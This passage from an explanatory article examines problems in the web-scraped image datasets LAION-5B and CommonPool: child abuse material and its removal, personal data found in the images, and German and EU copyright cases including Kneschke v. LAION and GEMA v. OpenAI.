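LAION urged everyone with an old copy to switch to the new version or delete the entries missing from it, but it cannot force them to. Correcting the table also doesn't change models that people have already trained. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

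The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement and described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. Days earlier, a researcher at Berkeley had asked why the model was still available. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies, and Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models derived from it.

It is unclear how much the abuse images affected what these models can produce. Thiel's report says that they probably had some influence, but that a model can also produce such images by combining things it learned separately from lawful pictures. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, from the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, reports that filtering training data offers only limited protection.

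### Can anyone audit a closed dataset?

LAION argues that open data is safer because anyone can inspect it and help correct it. Its critics largely agree that openness makes inspection possible. Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that audits like theirs depend on access to the data. Thiel said he could do his study only because the developers had been open about their training material, and that he expected closed models to have similar problems.

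LAION-5B was open to inspection, but it was not inspected in time. It was available for more than 20 months before LAION withdrew it, and every large download in that period could create new copies of abuse images. Birhane and colleagues point out that collecting a huge dataset takes less money and effort than examining it, and that the examining is usually left to researchers with few resources. A company that keeps its data and model on its own servers can delete material or block requests at any time, but LAION could do neither once people had their own copies.

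Evidence from Amazon supports Thiel's suspicion about closed data. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), the company reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material from its AI training data in 2025 and removed them before training. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, puts the number at 380,000 for the first half of the year, all matches with known abuse images and none AI-generated. According to NewsX, Amazon says that nearly all of the material came from outside sources such as the public web and that it tends to over-report.

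These numbers don't show that Amazon's data was worse than LAION's. Amazon checked its own collection and may have flagged harmless items, while Thiel searched only part of LAION-5B and outside experts checked his matches. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the size of Amazon's collection. Other companies' silence also doesn't show that their data is clean, because US law requires online services to report abuse material they become aware of, but not to look for it.

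Amazon compared its data with lists of known abuse images before anyone trained on it, which LAION had failed to do. But its reports were of little use to investigators because Amazon did not say where the images came from. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned the US reporting centre in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on. Thiel's team, by contrast, could pass on the address of every image it found, because LAION had published the links.

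## Did LAION need consent to use people's images?

The links that let Thiel's team trace abuse images also let people find their own photographs in LAION-5B. Some objected because they appeared in the pictures, others because they had taken them. LAION had asked neither group before it collected the images. Data protection law covers information about a person, including a recognisable face, while copyright gives the photographer control over copying. Permission from the photographer therefore doesn't replace permission from the person pictured, or vice versa. For example, a patient who lets a doctor photograph her for her medical file has not agreed to publication of the picture, whoever owns the copyright.

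### The people in the pictures

In 2022 a patient found private medical photographs of herself in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* recounts that one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images". In 2023 the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found a good deal of private and sensitive material in LAION's data. In 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch identified 399 links to photos of children. LAION objected that many of them held no private information.

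That may be true if "private" means secret, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, with no general exemption for what is already public. A clear photo of a child's face can be protected even without a name or an address. The figure of 399 counts only what Human Rights Watch found, and the total could be far higher.

The GDPR does not always require consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is an organisation's "legitimate interests", and the regulation relaxes some duties for scientific research. LAION could try to rely on these for a photograph of a busy street. Using the medical photographs is much harder to defend, because the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health information without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent or her own decision to make it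 public, and the patient had done neither. California's privacy law is looser, as it applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size and exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

### Is the problem LAION's alone?

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* examined CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs behind DataComp. Before releasing CommonPool in 2023, its makers discarded images and text that automatic filters flagged as toxic or sexually explicit. Their download tool also blurs every face their software detected, unless the user switches this off.

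In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection. They used software to flag likely personal information in the captions and in text visible in the images, then checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and health condition.

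The researchers estimated how many job applications in the collection could be matched to real people online. They ran a keyword search on a sample of one thousandth of the collection. It produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters and not obviously fake. They then looked for the applicants online and counted a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They matched 168 documents, which suggests about 168,000 in the whole collection, and they give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and not every applicant has a public profile. Some applicants had disclosed a disability or their children's dates of birth, presumably for an employer to read.

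The blurring software often missed faces, at least 100 million in the full collection by the researchers' estimate. In their sample, they found 139 pictures with faces where the caption or visible text linked a full name to race, religion or sexual orientation. The software had detected no face in 20 of them.

So a team that took more care over faces had much the same problem. CommonPool and LAION-5B both come from Common Crawl and overlap substantially, which makes it likely that LAION-5B contains similar documents, even if the rates differ. The overlap also means that this finding is not independent evidence about web datasets in general.

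### What deleting a link leaves behind

LAION's reply to the patient was unhelpful but partly right. If LAION deletes a link, the picture stays on the website, where anyone can see it and the next crawler can collect it again. Getting the website to delete the picture prevents this, but only for that copy. The CommonPool researchers traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool had collected it from a different site, which had its own copy, so deleting the original post would not have removed it from the dataset.

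Neither step affects existing copies or trained models. Most training pictures probably cannot be recovered from a model, but some can. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* cites an experiment that regenerated more than a thousand training pictures from several image generators.

People also have to know that they are in a dataset before they can complain. LAION's search page helped them find out while it was online, but it also helped strangers look for them.

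Website owners who change their minds face the same difficulty. When the researchers downloaded their CommonPool sample, 21.4% of the links failed. In 19% of those failures, or about half a million images, the server denied access. All of those images had been downloadable in 2023, so the refusals came too late to stop the first downloads.

### A photographer goes to court

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, found "heaps" of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets in April 2023 and asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it kept only links.

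Kneschke's lawsuit avoided that defence by targeting an earlier step, when LAION downloaded the pictures to check them against their captions. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the preview image of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website. The agency had banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release. Kneschke asked for an injunction against the copying.

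EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which German law defines as automated analysis of works to obtain information from them. Anyone, including a company, can use the general exception unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, an opt-out is valid only in machine-readable form. The research exception is for research organisations that meet certain conditions, such as having non-commercial aims, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Both exceptions cover only works that the user can lawfully access. LAION needs only one of the exceptions to apply to defeat Kneschke's claim.

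LAION won twice in Hamburg, before the Regional Court on 27 September 2024 and the Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025. But the two courts disagreed about the opt-out, as Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, a law firm's analysis, explains:

| Question | Regional Court (2024) | Higher Regional Court (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exception apply? | Yes | Yes |
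| Does the general exception apply? | Left open, leaning towards no | Yes |
| Was the agency's ban a valid opt-out? | Probably | Not shown to be machine-readable in 2021 |

The appeal court treated LAION's download of the image as a copy. Neither Kneschke nor his agency had permitted it, so LAION needed a copyright exception.

The judges held that checking whether an image matches its caption is text and data mining, because it produces information. They rejected the idea that mining must uncover something hidden. They also considered it irrelevant whether later AI training would count as mining.

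Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the appeal court's press release, reports that an agency's opt-out also counts for the photographer who sells through it. However, the agency had written its opt-out in ordinary language, and Kneschke had to show that this was machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. He pointed out that tools such as ChatGPT can read terms of use, but these were not widely available in 2021. He also argued that someone could easily have written a program to detect such opt-outs at the time, but the court refused to consider this argument because he had raised it too late.

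The judges tied machine-readability to the technology available at the time, so a ban written in ordinary sentences could be valid now that language models read them well. A company that ignored such a ban in 2026 could not count on the same result as LAION.

Finally, the judges held that LAION was a non-commercial research organisation and that building the dataset was applied research. LAION had worked methodically, others could check its work, and the aim was to gain knowledge later. Bird & Bird add that the court regarded new filtering methods, such as LAION's use of CLIP, as scientific work in their own right.

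The court also applied the three-step test, an EU rule that allows any copyright exception only in certain special cases, and only if it does not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. The judges found that a copy made for analysis did not compete with Kneschke's sales, and they considered the risk of competition from future AI models too abstract to change this. They also reasoned that the law had given him a way to opt out, but this argument is weak here because his agency had tried to keep bots away and failed only in how it worded the restriction.

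### The "data laundering" charge

Critics call LAION's role "data laundering" because a non-profit collects material under rules meant for research and companies then exploit it. This criticism has some merit. Stability AI's founder paid for computing because he wanted LAION's data for a product, and his company later trained commercial models on it.

German law denies the research exception to an organisation over which a private company has decisive influence. Kneschke failed to prove that any company had such influence over LAION. Bird & Bird report that the appeal court did not regard providing computing power, or paying $5,000 for access to data, as control over LAION's research. Some LAION members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, but this did not prove decisive influence without evidence that they controlled LAION on their employers' behalf. The judges also accepted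 that an open dataset is available to everyone, including companies.

This is a sensible reading of the rule, since a stricter one could disqualify any university laboratory that accepts equipment from industry. But it doesn't answer the main complaint, because a company doesn't need to control a non-profit that already wants to build what the company needs.

The laundering is legally incomplete, though. LAION saves a company the work of finding and sorting pictures, but it distributes links, so a company that trains on LAION-5B has to make its own copies and needs its own legal basis for them. In Germany, an ordinary company would have to rely on the general exception and respect valid opt-outs. LAION's tables have no column for opt-outs, so the company would have to check the websites itself.

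### The Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026 under the number I ZR 281/25. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch stressed that the case was only about making the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained on it. He confirmed that the download was a copy. The remaining question was whether a copyright exception allowed it.

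Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not done any data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the procedure a textbook example of mining. The wording of the German statute favours LAION, because it defines mining as the analysis of "one or more" works. LAION also repeated the comparison billions of times. But the German rule implements an EU directive, so a court cannot decide the question on the German wording alone.

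Koch explained that if the directive leaves questions open, his court must refer them to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The German judges would decide Kneschke's case after receiving the answers, which could take a long time. Six days after the hearing, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was "poised" to make such a referral. She listed text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception as the issues.

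At the hearing, the court said it would announce the date of its decision later. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on the news site Zeitgeistish, gives the date as 17 December 2026. The court could refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union instead of issuing a final judgment.

### Training and outputs

Whatever the outcome, Kneschke's case will not settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted pictures, or when a generated image infringes copyright. Bird & Bird read the Hamburg appeal judgment as extending the general exception to training generative AI. The judges discussed this, but their decision did not depend on it, because LAION's comparison of images with their captions was enough for the exception to apply.

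A Munich court has ruled on a model itself, in a case that GEMA, a society that manages music rights, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics, with some changes, when GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions such as what a song's lyrics were. Web search was off, so the lyrics came from the model.

LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) distinguishes assembling training data from training a model. The general exception covers copies that a developer needs to assemble the data. It can also apply to training, as long as the model only extracts information such as grammar and common word combinations. But a model that has memorised a song's lyrics contains a copy of them, and the exception doesn't apply because that copy isn't used for further analysis. The court added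 that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not permit them to train on copyrighted works at all.

The judgment gives dataset makers only indirect support. GEMA had not sued over the first phase, so the judges did not need to rule on it, and an appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Munich and Hamburg rulings are still compatible, because LAION may have been entitled to copy a photograph for analysis even if a developer infringes copyright with a model that memorises it. If courts extend the Munich reasoning to image generators, the developers of Stable Diffusion face more legal risk than LAION, since CompVis had observed that its model memorised some training images.

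The same Munich court was stricter about data collection in a judgment of 31 July 2026, which prohibited a company from copying GEMA's music in the United States to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) identifies the company as Suno and reports that it had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. The court applied US law to the American copying, but the German exceptions also require lawful access, even for research. The question of lawful access could therefore arise for LAION-BVD, which comes almost entirely from YouTube.

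An EU-wide answer on training may also have to wait. The EU's top court is considering a case that the publisher Like Company brought over Google's Gemini chatbot, and one of the court's advocates general gave his advice in November. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training involves copying protected works and discusses at length whether the mining exception covers it. But it treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they agree with it on this point, they can decide the case without ruling on training.
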